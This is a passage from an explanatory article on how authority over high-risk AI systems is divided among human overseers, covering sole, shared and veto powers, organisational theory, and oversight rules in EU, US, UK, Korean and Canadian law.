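# Who holds authority over high-risk AI: sole, shared and veto powers in human oversight

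## What does it mean to have authority over an AI system?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people monitor an AI system and step in when it goes wrong. It matters most for high-risk AI systems, which can seriously affect people's safety or rights, such as tools that score loan applicants, rank job candidates or read medical scans. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points out that an organisation has to assign people to oversight, train them and give them a place in its structure.

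An overseer who spots a bad decision also needs the power to act on it, so the EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give their overseers authority. Authority is the power to make a decision take effect or to keep it from taking effect. One manager may hold it alone, two may have to agree, or a safety officer may be able to block what everyone else wants. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, must choose among the same arrangements for deciding whether to release a new model.

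### Outputs, running systems and development decisions

Suppose a bank's credit-scoring tool refuses a loan because it has misread a self-employed applicant's income. A loan officer with authority over single outputs can reverse the refusal, but the tool will keep running and misread the next such applicant too. The head of credit risk may be able to suspend the tool, which is authority over a running system. Neither can make the tool's developer retrain it. The provider, the organisation that develops the system and puts it on the market, has authority over development decisions, which are whether to train a model, let staff use it or release it. The bank is a deployer, an organisation that uses the system.

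Different people often hold these powers. In a hospital example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist corrects the AI-generated report on one patient, a clinical lead suspends the tool for the affected conditions and reports to the vendor, and a governance committee restricts it to certain patient groups. A register that listed only one overseer would leave out most of this authority.

Research on human oversight deals mainly with outputs and running systems. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), for instance, covers only systems in operation and leaves out the provider's design choices. An account of authority over development decisions has to draw more on the study of companies and their boards. Stop authority, the power to halt something already under way, exists in both operation and development. An analyst can have it over a scoring tool, and an executive can have it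 over a training run.

### Sole, shared, veto and advisory

For example, the bank might have to decide whether to replace its scoring tool with a new version. The head of lending wants the change, and the compliance officer has doubts. If the compliance officer has sole authority, she decides without needing anyone's agreement. If they share authority, both must agree before the new version goes live, and both answer for it. If she has a veto, the head of lending decides, but she can block the change, say within five working days. If her role is advisory, she has a right to be heard, but the head of lending can go ahead despite her objections.

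| The compliance officer's position | Can she make the change alone? | Can she prevent it? | If she does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole authority | Yes | Yes | The old version stays |
| Shared authority | No | Yes | The old version stays |
| Veto authority | No | Yes | The new version goes live |
| Advisory role | No | No | The new version goes live |

Joint sign-off gives each signatory a veto, since withholding one signature is enough to stop the change. Shared authority and veto authority differ when somebody fails to act, because a change that needs sign-off stops, while one that is only open to veto goes ahead. Baum and Laux call a required approval a "gate" and a veto window a "switch". They place the break between the two at levels 5 and 6 of a well-known scale of automation by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. At level 5 a computer acts if a human approves, and at level 6 it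 acts unless the human objects within a limited time. On the scale this is one more step towards autonomy, but Baum and Laux consider it a change of kind, because the human's contribution is no longer necessary.

The point about a human and a machine also applies to two people. If the compliance officer is ill or busy with other work, no one opens the gate or presses the switch. A pure veto also doesn't let her start anything. If she thinks the bank should move to a safer tool, she can veto every alternative and still not bring in the safer one. A joint signatory can't act alone either, but her signature is one of the two acts that bring about the change, so she answers for it.

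If an organisation defines a "veto" so that nothing proceeds until its holder gives clearance, it has created a joint sign-off.

The effect of shared authority depends on whether people are deciding to start a system or to stop it, which a list of names and roles easily hides. If two people must agree to switch a system on, either can keep it off, but if both must agree to suspend it once it is running, either can keep it on. Requiring agreement protects whatever happens by default, so an organisation that wants caution in both decisions needs two people to start the system and only one to stop it.

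### The captain and the dispatcher

US airline rules come close to this pattern. An airline dispatcher plans flights and follows their progress from the ground. Section 121.533 of the federal aviation regulations, in eCFR's *Subpart T—Flight Operations*, makes the captain and the dispatcher "jointly responsible" for preflight planning, for delays and for releasing the flight. Under eCFR's *Responsibility for dispatch release*, they may sign the release only if both believe the flight can be made safely, so either one can keep the aircraft on the ground. The dispatcher must also cancel or replan the flight if either of them thinks it cannot operate safely as planned.

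The arrangement changes in the air, where the captain commands the aircraft and crew and is the "final authority" on the aircraft's operation under eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*. The dispatcher keeps monitoring the flight and passing on safety information. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the captain may depart from procedures and even regulations as far as safety requires. A dispatcher who learns of such an emergency must tell the captain, find out what the captain decides and have the decision recorded. The dispatcher declares an emergency and acts himself only if he cannot reach the captain. Whoever declares the emergency must then report any deviation in writing.

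Authority over the same activity is therefore shared before departure and nearly sole in flight, with a substitute decision-maker if the first can't be reached. This is probably because two people have time to consult each other before departure, while in flight a disagreement may do more harm than a mistake.

Two captains can also hold different powers over the same decision, depending on their operator. For some large aircraft outside ordinary airline service, eCFR's *Flight release authority* makes release a joint judgement by default, but lets the operator authorise the captain to release the flight alone.

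A bank could copy the structure fairly directly by requiring two signatures to introduce a new scoring model and letting one duty analyst suspend it at night. The analogy is limited because a flight lands within hours, while a scoring tool may run for years with no natural moment to reconsider its use. The captain is also on board, and so has a personal motive to keep the flight safe that few AI oversight jobs can provide.

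### Do laws or standards define these levels?

No AI law or standard appears to define sole, shared and veto authority as a set, so they are best treated as a way to classify arrangements, not as legal terms. The AI Act requires overseers to have authority but does not divide it into kinds. Under GOVERN 3.2, a control from the risk framework of the US standards institute NIST, organisations should "define and differentiate" oversight roles (as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *GOVERN-3.2*), but the control does not specify those roles. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a checklist question about who is responsible for human oversight, for example the developer or the recruiter, but a full answer need not state whether that person decides alone. A definition could come from EN 18229-1, the European standard on human oversight that VDE, a German engineering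 association, recommends to organisations preparing for the Act. It was still in development in December 2025, according to AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency.

The usual terms for AI oversight describe how people relate to a machine, but they don't settle what happens when two of those people disagree. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, distinguish a human "in command", who keeps ultimate authority over the system, from one "in the loop", who takes an active part in its decisions, and one "on the loop", who supervises and steps in when needed.

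The closest analogy is in EU merger law, which has to establish who controls a company. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a legal guide, explains that a shareholder has "positive" sole control if it can take the strategic decisions on its own. It has "negative" sole control if it cannot do that but is the only shareholder able to veto them. Two shareholders who can each veto strategic decisions have joint control, because they must reach a consensus. Merger law thus treats the veto as a route to sole or joint control instead of a third category, and whether a veto gives control depends on what it covers. Chambers' *Merger Control 2025* (2025) notes that a veto over liquidating the company would not normally give control by itself. An AI safety committee's veto should be assessed in the same way, since the power to block changes to the committee's charter does not let it block the release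 of a model.

### Authority, responsibility and accountability

Authority is a power, while responsibility and accountability are burdens, and an organisation can give them to different people. In the everyday sense, a person's responsibilities are the tasks and results they are expected to look after. Gaube and colleagues list authority and responsibility separately in their template for documenting oversight, with the ability to halt a system under authority and the duty to monitor it under responsibility.

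*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) offers a stricter, moral sense of authority, in which a person is responsible for something only if they can affect it, know enough about the situation and control their own actions. A loan officer who cannot reverse refusals is then not morally responsible for them, whatever her job description contains. Several people can meet these conditions at once, so sharing responsibility does not have to reduce it for any of them.

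Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences. It can make overseers more attentive, but it can also backfire, as Sterz and colleagues observe: an overseer who must file a report after every override, and who doubts she could defend overriding, may accept an output she believes is wrong.

People can delegate authority and still keep the responsibility that comes with it. Under the same eCFR rules, the director of operations for charter flights may delegate the functions of starting or diverting a flight, but not the responsibility for them. The reverse is more worrying, and Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight structures that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. Even when overseers have the means, recording their names may not settle who should act. When Gaube and colleagues filled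 in their template for a hiring system, they found a risk that responsibility would diffuse across its two designated overseers.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) draws the standard distinction between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which is effective control over the decision. In the paper's model, real authority goes to whoever has the information. A compliance officer, for example, may hold a formal veto for years and never be in a position to use it.

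The model has a boss and a subordinate who must choose one project or none. The projects look identical until somebody investigates, and some are bad enough that choosing blind would be foolish. At some cost in effort, the boss learns what every project is worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. A boss who knows picks her own favourite. If only the subordinate knows, he recommends *his* favourite and she approves it, because on average it still brings her a fraction α of the profit *B* she would get from hers. If neither knows, nothing happens. Her expected payoff, with *g*(*E*) as the cost of her own investigation, is

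*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e·α·B* − *g*(*E*).

The subordinate has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)·*e*. In an invented example, a release committee has time to understand one proposal in five (*E* = 0.2), and the engineers understand theirs nine times in ten (*e* = 0.9). Although the committee holds all of the formal authority, the engineers' choice goes through 72% of the time and the committee's own choice 20% of the time, while no project goes ahead in the remaining 8%.

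Approving is the committee's best move given what it knows, not a sign of laziness. Aghion and Tirole identify conditions that shift real authority downwards, including overload, urgency and a requirement that several superiors agree unanimously before they intervene. The last condition matters for shared authority because a team gains power when two executives must agree before they can overrule it, even though the organisation chart shows more people above it.

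Closer control also has drawbacks. A subordinate who expects to be overruled has less reason to investigate, and if his aims differ enough from his boss's, he may also tell her less. A committee that scrutinises everything could therefore receive worse proposals. This is a theoretical prediction, and how far it holds for real release committees is an empirical question. The basic mechanism doesn't require a human subordinate. A loan officer who cannot tell a good credit score from a bad one has much the same reason as a boss who cannot judge a subordinate's proposal to accept whatever the tool produces.

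Regulators have begun to consider whether human reviewers can exercise their authority in practice, not just whether they formally hold it. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), draft European Commission guidelines provide that adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class if the reviewer cannot actually overturn its output.

### What an overseer needs besides the title

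Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions that an overseer must meet to be effective, by which they mean able to reduce risk. The first three are also their conditions for moral responsibility.

Causal power is the ability to make a difference to the system or its effects. An overseer lacks it if the stop button doesn't work or the workplace routinely ignores the overseer's actions. An option that lasts only a split second doesn't provide it either, so a veto window can be too short to be useful. Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what could go wrong and which action would help. Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion or boredom can destroy it. The paper's hypothetical example is a job watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles, where the work is so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering.

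The last condition is fitting intentions, which means that an overseer must want to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone else's interests. Overseers can fail this condition through malice, as when a racist overseer overrides a university admissions tool whenever it ranks people of colour highly, but they probably fail more often because their duties conflict. Sterz and colleagues describe an HR manager who must both invite only the best candidates and correct unfairness in the tool that ranks them. These duties conflict if the only way to correct the unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper.

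A designation, the recorded assignment of a person to an oversight task, can confer permissions, which are one part of causal power, but it cannot by itself supply knowledge, attention or motive. The conditions are matters of degree, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much of each is enough, since a factory robot and an admissions tool have different requirements. They also wrote the conditions for a single overseer. Where several people share the work, Gaube and colleagues add coordination to what overseers need in order to intervene. Two signatories can each have the power and knowledge to stop a bad release and still both sign because each assumes the other has checked.

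## Which laws require organisations to name overseers, and with what powers?

Most current rules on human oversight of AI require an organisation to put somebody in charge, or to describe how it divides responsibility, but let it choose between sole, shared and veto authority. A few rules specify which it must use, mainly for decisions that are hard to undo, such as acting on a face match or fielding an autonomous weapon. The rules also differ on whether anyone outside the organisation learns the overseer's name.

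### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, the provider must supply a system that people can oversee, and the deployer must appoint the people who oversee it.

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the provider's duties in the text in force since 27 July 2026. A provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the vendor of a credit-scoring tool might build in a control that suspends automatic refusals, and tell banks in the instructions to have a trained officer look at every refusal close to the cut-off.

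Article 14(4) lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions, interpret the output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking. They must also have the power to decide against using the system in a particular situation, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

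These requirements apply to the product. A bank could still forbid its staff to press a tool's stop button, so the deployer has a separate duty. Article 26(2) (European Commission, *Article 26*) says deployers must assign oversight to individual people who are competent and trained for it, and must give them enough authority and support. A bank therefore can't meet the duty by naming its compliance department, although it can assign several people.

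The Act does not define "authority", but the most natural reading is that the people assigned must be allowed to use the override and stop functions when the situation calls for it. The Act does not require one person to hold all of these powers, and Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and activities. For example, a bank could let loan officers reverse refusals on their own, reserve suspension for the head of credit risk, and require two signatures before the tool goes back into service.

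A harder case is a bank that lets loan officers override the tool only if the branch manager agrees. The bank can argue that the officer and the manager together hold the necessary authority. A critic can answer that the officer, who watches the outputs, can't act on what she sees. The critic's argument seems stronger if the manager is often unavailable. But the text doesn't settle the point, and courts won't hear cases on these duties until late 2027 at the earliest.

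The provider's instructions also limit the bank's freedom. The freedom in Article 26(3) is for implementing the oversight measures the provider has indicated, and Article 26(1) requires the deployer to follow the instructions for use. A provider that wrote a two-person review into its instructions would seem to have prescribed shared authority for all its customers.

Article 26(5) also requires a deployer to suspend use of a system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. These duties fall on the organisation as a whole, and the Act does not specify which employee decides to suspend use. A bank where only a monthly committee could do so would struggle to comply, so in practice deployers have reason to give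 somebody the authority to stop the system between meetings. Banks and other financial institutions fulfil the duty to monitor the system by complying with the internal governance rules of EU financial services law.

None of this makes the overseer's name public. The bank must tell loan applicants that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them, but it need not tell them who can reverse its output. Article 17 requires the provider to have an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff, and the declaration of conformity gives the name and function of the person who signed it. That person vouches for the product's compliance but need not take part in overseeing it.

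Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act doesn't explicitly require a register of overseers, but a deployer will find it hard to prove compliance without one. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that a regulator can observe whether an organisation assigned and trained somebody, but that it is much harder to verify whether that person can overturn an output. Inspectors are therefore likely to ask for the record of assignment, though it is weak evidence of the power to overturn outputs that the Act is meant to secure.

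### Two people for a biometric match

The Act sets a minimum number of people to check one kind of output, a match from a remote biometric identification system. These systems recognise people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act or make a decision based on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

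Suppose a football stadium uses such a system to find banned supporters. Two members of staff must each confirm a match before stewards remove anybody. They share authority over acting on the output, so the person stays if either of them declines or does nothing. The rule does not require two people to agree before the system is switched off.

Article 12 of the Act also requires these systems to log the identity of the people who verified each result. Deployers must keep the logs, which the public doesn't see, for at least six months. Recital 73, which explains the rule but isn't binding, suggests that automatic logging of the two verifications can be enough, and that one of the two people may be the system's operator.

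The two-person check has a wide exception for systems used in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where it does not apply if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. In these fields a mistaken match can lead to an arrest or a deportation, and public authorities have the most reason to use the technology. A police force can't waive the check on its own, however, because the exception depends on a law.

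The Act gives a body outside the police the power to stop one type of police search. When police use a system to search recorded material for a particular suspect or convicted person, Article 26(10) requires them to request authorisation from a judge, or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to judicial review. They may ask beforehand or up to 48 hours later. If authorisation is refused, they must stop the search immediately and delete the linked personal data. The first identification of a potential suspect is exempt if it rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. These rules let police start a search with little delay, but a wrongful search may run for two days or more before the judge or authority rules.

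### The postponed timetable

Most duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

Under the new dates in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone systems in Annex III, which cover fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. They apply from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products covered by the EU product-safety laws in section A of Annex I. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, describes the same postponement. Credit scoring is in Annex III, so a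 bank has until December 2027 to appoint overseers with the authority that Article 26 requires.

Some banks may have longer to appoint overseers because, under Article 111(2), systems already on the market before the duties start generally come under them only after a significant change in design. A scoring tool that a bank introduces in 2026 and leaves largely unchanged could therefore run well past 2027 without an overseer appointed under the Act.

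### What the EU code asks of frontier developers

The Act treats general-purpose models separately from high-risk systems. Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", can demonstrate compliance through a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, commits signatories to a written framework for managing systemic risks. Commitment 8 separates four responsibilities and describes where a company would normally place them.

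| Responsibility | What it involves | Where a company would normally place it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk | A board committee, such as a risk committee, or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research |
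| Support and monitoring | Supporting the risk processes and checking on them | At least one executive who does not run those activities, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Assuring the board that the processes are adequate | An internal audit head or similar, with outside auditors where appropriate |

A company that allocates responsibility this way is presumed to have met the commitment, though it may choose another structure. The commitment also covers resources, including staff, money, information and computing power. Information matters because, as Aghion and Tirole's model showed, real authority tends to go to whoever has it.

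The separation between ownership and monitoring is the most demanding part. The head of research, who wants the model released, cannot also be the only executive checking whether it is safe. But the code does not give the chief risk officer a veto. It requires a company to determine whether a model's risks are acceptable and decide on that basis whether to proceed, but it does not specify who decides. Under Commitment 8, one developer could require the chief risk officer's signature for every release, and another could let its chief executive decide after hearing the chief risk officer's advice.

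The company has to describe the allocation in its framework, and Samwald and colleagues give the EU's AI Office the right to an unredacted copy within five business days of the company confirming the framework. The framework must also explain whether and how input from outsiders, including governments, influences the decision to proceed with a model, so it should mention any government's ability to delay a release. However, the framework can use job titles instead of names throughout, and the public may see only a summary.

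### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risk. Among other things, the framework must describe their internal governance practices for ensuring that its processes are carried out, and how they review risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law does not require them to name a responsible executive or give anyone a veto.

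SB 53 is more specific about what officers and directors must be told. A large developer must provide an anonymous channel for employees who work on these risks to report dangers or violations. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in the report. This makes it harder for a director to claim later not to have known about a warning, but receiving a report does not in itself give a director the authority to stop a release.

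New York came closer to requiring a named person. Its original RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, required developers to designate senior compliance personnel in a published safety protocol, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended law replaced that protocol with a framework modelled on California's. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a legal alert, reports that the governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

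The New York State Legislature's amending bill, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, no longer requires developers to designate senior personnel. It contains the same general duty as California's law to describe internal governance practices. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had, with their affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

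The amended Act does require a large developer to name a first, second and third point of contact, in a disclosure statement filed with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The developer must renew the statement every two years, and sooner if the information materially changes. The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed, without the contact details. The point of contact is responsible for receiving official inquiries, so a junior lawyer with no say over any model could fill the role. New York has therefore replaced a senior person responsible for compliance with a contact for the regulator. This is a real loss, though the original wording would not obviously have given the senior person power over a release either.

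Both states also penalise large developers for failing to comply with their own published frameworks, which could matter more than a designation. The company chooses the level of authority its framework gives overseers. But if it writes that no model will be released without its safety committee's approval, releasing one without that approval breaks the law as well as company policy.

This arguably rewards vagueness, because a framework that mentions "appropriate senior review" is harder to violate than one that gives a named officer a veto. New York's text partly addresses this by requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. But a developer may change its framework and has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so a company could withdraw its safety committee's veto in the week before a contested release and tell the public afterwards.

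### Senior managers in British finance

British financial regulation holds individuals responsible for a firm's activities, whatever technology the firm uses. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, people in specified senior roles at banks, insurers and other financial firms need a regulator's approval before they start. The firm must submit a statement of responsibilities for each of them to the regulator and keep it up to date. Larger firms must also keep a map showing how these responsibilities fit together, and ensure that every part of the business has a senior manager with overall responsibility for it.

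A bank's credit-scoring tool falls to whoever is responsible for the area that uses it, usually with some responsibility for the chief risk officer, as there is no separate "senior manager for AI". The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, expects the larger banks within the scope of its model-risk principles to identify a senior manager with overall responsibility for managing model risk. Those principles also cover AI models.

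The regime is also unusually clear about shared responsibility. Regulators expect a firm to give each prescribed responsibility to one senior manager, and to let two people share it only with a good reason, such as a job share or a handover. Each person who shares a responsibility is accountable for all of it, so two executives at the bank could not defend themselves by saying that each had looked after half of the scoring tool.

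The Financial Services Register publicly lists senior managers and their roles, but not their statements of responsibilities. A customer can therefore find out who a bank's chief risk officer is, but not necessarily whether that officer is responsible for the tool that rejected their loan application.

The regime leaves open how a senior manager makes decisions. A firm should give this manager enough authority to do the job, but its board can still overrule her, and she can delegate the daily work. The law makes her answerable for taking reasonable steps without making her the sole decision-maker. The Treasury and the regulators began reforming the regime in July 2025, so details such as which roles need prior approval may change.

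### South Korea and Canada

South Korea requires the most public disclosure of who oversees an AI system. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires businesses that provide high-impact AI, or products and services that use it, to have people manage and supervise the AI. High-impact AI includes systems for hiring and loan screening. The Act's enforcement decree requires the business to post the name and contact details of the person who manages and supervises the system, along with the main points of its plans for managing risk and protecting users.

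A rejected loan applicant in Seoul may therefore be able to find a name that an applicant in Paris could not. But the Act gives the named overseer a task without defining their powers, so a business could publish the name of someone who can only pass complaints to a committee. Publishing a name tells outsiders whom to contact when something goes wrong, which can help an overseer who has the authority to act on complaints but not one who lacks it.

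Canada takes nearly the opposite approach and regulates the overseer's rank. The federal government's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them, such as those on benefits or permits. Before putting a system into production, a department must complete and publish an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire whose score places the system on one of four levels. The levels range from I, for brief and reversible effects, to IV, for permanent ones.

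A Level III system needs approval to operate from the deputy head, usually the department's most senior civil servant, while a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. At both levels, a human must also make the final decision in each case. The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme is responsible for meeting the directive, unless the deputy head names someone else. The directive does not require a list of overseers, but the holders of these posts are easy to identify because they are public offices.

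This design makes it difficult to hide a consequential system in a junior team. It also sends the most difficult cases to people who have little time to examine them, so real authority may stay with the programme team that prepares the file. The directive partly counters this by requiring outside peer review of higher-impact systems, which provides information from outside the team. The questionnaire is another weak point, because the department that wants the system supplies the answers that determine who has to approve it.

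### Autonomous weapons in the US military

The most detailed allocation of authority in this group is military. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development begins, and three must also approve it before the military fields it.

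The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer, take part in the decisions on both development and fielding. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for fielding. All three must approve each time, so any one of them can block the weapon. Before development, they must verify, among other things, that the design allows commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Before fielding, they must verify that the military has tested the weapon under realistic conditions and that trained operators have clear procedures for deactivating it.

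The weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, targets, missions or operating environment take it substantially outside what the officials approved. Few civilian rules deal so directly with systems that change after approval.

A weapon can avoid the review through an exemption or a waiver. The exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons, certain operator-supervised defensive systems that engage objects instead of people, and systems that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects. Programme staff must document why an exemption applies, but the three officials need not agree with them. In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. The deputy secretary therefore has sole authority to waive the review, although authority to approve a weapon is shared.

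Most of these offices' decisions are not public, although the offices themselves are. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) says the department has disclosed little about which weapons go through the process. Congress should know more because, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the defence secretary must report annually to the defence committees, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The secretary must also notify the committees within 30 days of any change to the directive.

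The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered an updated directive within 90 days and an annual review after that. The deadline passed in early September, but the 2023 directive still appears to be the latest public version, so it is uncertain whether three officials will still have to agree.

The memorandum also restricts who can hold a veto. It instructs national security agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no commercial entity, including the developer, can block the use of an AI system that service members depend on, or disable or degrade it. The White House presents this as protecting troops and the chain of command. There is a serious argument for the rule, since a supplier answers to its shareholders and could withdraw a system in the middle of an operation. The drawback is that the developer,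 which knows best how the model fails, can warn about a problem but cannot stop the system.

### Which rules prescribe a level of authority?

The rules that prescribe an authority level apply to decisions identifiable in advance, such as acting on a match, starting a government system or fielding a weapon. They largely leave continuous supervision, where an overseer may have to intervene at any moment, to the organisation. They also require agreement to proceed, but never to stop, which favours caution as long as somebody is available to stop the system.

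| Rule | Who must be identified | Authority level | Is the name public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26(2) | People assigned to oversee a high-risk system | Left to the deployer, within the provider's instructions | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | At least two people who verify each biometric match | Prescribed: shared, with exceptions for police, border and asylum uses | No, but the system logs it |
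| EU code of practice, Commitment 8 | Holders of four risk responsibilities, by role | Left to the developer | No |
| California, SB 53 | Nobody; the developer describes its governance | Left to the developer, which must follow its own framework | No |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Three points of contact | Left to the developer, which must follow its own framework | No |
| UK senior managers regime | A senior manager for each area | Left to the firm, though each person sharing a responsibility answers for all of it | Yes, with the role |
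| South Korea, AI Basic Act | The person who supervises a high-impact system | Left to the business | Yes |
| Canada, Directive on Automated Decision-Making | The approving office | Prescribed for higher-impact systems: the deputy head or the Treasury Board | By office |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Three senior officials at each stage | Prescribed: shared, with a waiver by one official | By office |

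## How does the choice between sole, shared and veto authority change which mistakes get through?

Someone who decides whether an AI system is safe enough to use can approve an unsafe system or block a safe one. Requiring more people to agree lets fewer unsafe systems through but blocks more safe ones, and letting any one person approve has the opposite effect. An organisation therefore needs to know which mistake would be worse for it before it can choose sensibly between sole, shared and veto authority.

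The standard model of this trade-off comes from *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986), which compares "hierarchies", where a project needs every reviewer's approval, with "polyarchies", where one approval is enough. Sah and Stiglitz were modelling investment projects in planned and market economies, but the arithmetic applies to any yes-or-no approval.

### The error rates of each rule

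Suppose a bank must approve each new version of its credit-scoring tool, and every version is either safe or unsafe. Each reviewer has the same probability *b* of approving an unsafe version and the same probability *a* of blocking a safe one. One reviewer's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

If *n* reviewers must all approve, an unsafe version gets through only when every reviewer misses the problem, with probability *b*ⁿ, and a safe version is blocked when at least one reviewer rejects it, with probability 1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ. If one reviewer's approval is enough, an unsafe version gets through when at least one reviewer misses the problem, with probability 1 − (1 − *b*)ⁿ, and a safe version is blocked only when every reviewer rejects it, with probability *a*ⁿ.

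A majority vote among three reviewers approves an unsafe version when at least two of them miss the problem, which has probability 3*b*²(1 − *b*) + *b*³. Replacing *b* with *a* gives the probability that they block a safe version. These are all cases of a general formula in Sah and Stiglitz (1988), *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, for a committee of *n* people that needs *k* approvals.

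The table uses the invented values *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.2.

| Rule | Unsafe versions approved | Safe versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One decider | 20% | 10% |
| Two reviewers, both must approve | 4% | 19% |
| Three reviewers, all must approve | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| Three reviewers, majority decides | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| Two reviewers, either may approve | 36% | 1% |
| Three reviewers, any one may approve | 48.8% | 0.1% |

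Extra signatures soon bring diminishing returns. If 100 of 1,000 versions are unsafe, a sole decider would approve 20 unsafe ones and block 90 safe ones. Requiring two signatures would reduce the unsafe approvals to 4 but increase the blocked safe versions to 171. A third signature would catch about three more unsafe versions and block about 73 more safe ones.

A majority vote of three reviewers makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than a sole decider, but it takes more work. The bank can save some of that work by calling in the third reviewer only when the first two disagree, which happens for 18% of safe versions and 32% of unsafe ones.

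Letting any one person approve is dangerous when many people have that power. If five branch managers could each switch on the new version for the whole bank, there would be a 67% chance that at least one would approve an unsafe version. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) describes the general problem that when several well-meaning people can each act on their own judgement, somebody will act more often than is best for everyone.

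The two-reviewer rules differ only when the reviewers disagree. In that case, the bank blocks the version if it requires both signatures and approves it if one is enough. A sole decider's error rates lie exactly halfway between those of the two rules, as if the bank had asked two people and tossed a coin whenever they disagreed.

In the model, a sole decider is therefore never strictly the best choice if extra review is free. The case for sole authority has to rest on other things, such as speed, saving reviewers' time, or the greater care people may take when nobody else will check their work.

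### Does the pattern appear in real organisations?

The best large test comes from finance. In *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance*, Csaszar (2012) examined more than 150,000 stock purchases by 609 US mutual funds. He used analysts' descriptions to sort the funds by whether the managers had to agree on a purchase, any manager could buy alone, or there was only one manager. He judged each choice by the stock's return over the next quarter.

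Funds that let any manager buy without the others' agreement bought roughly 30% to 50% more stocks than funds that required agreement. They also missed fewer good stocks and bought more bad ones, as the model predicts. Funds with a single manager fell in between on average, but their difference from the funds that required agreement was not statistically significant.

The effect was modest, and structure explained very little of the variation in errors between funds. Funds almost never changed their structure during the period, so Csaszar could not observe the same fund under two rules. He also found no effect on sales of stocks. Fund managers told him that buying was deliberate, while selling was often semi-automatic, triggered by price limits or tax considerations. An approval rule probably makes little difference when people don't really deliberate.

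The evidence also comes from people choosing stocks, where missing a dollar's gain is as bad as losing a dollar. With AI systems, one of the two mistakes can do much more harm than the other.

### How relative cost decides the best rule

The bank needs two facts to choose a rule: how common unsafe versions are, and how much worse it is to approve one than to block a safe one. The 1988 paper combines them in a single number:

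β = (share of versions that are unsafe × cost of approving one) ÷ (share that are safe × cost of blocking one).

The expected loss under any rule is then proportional to

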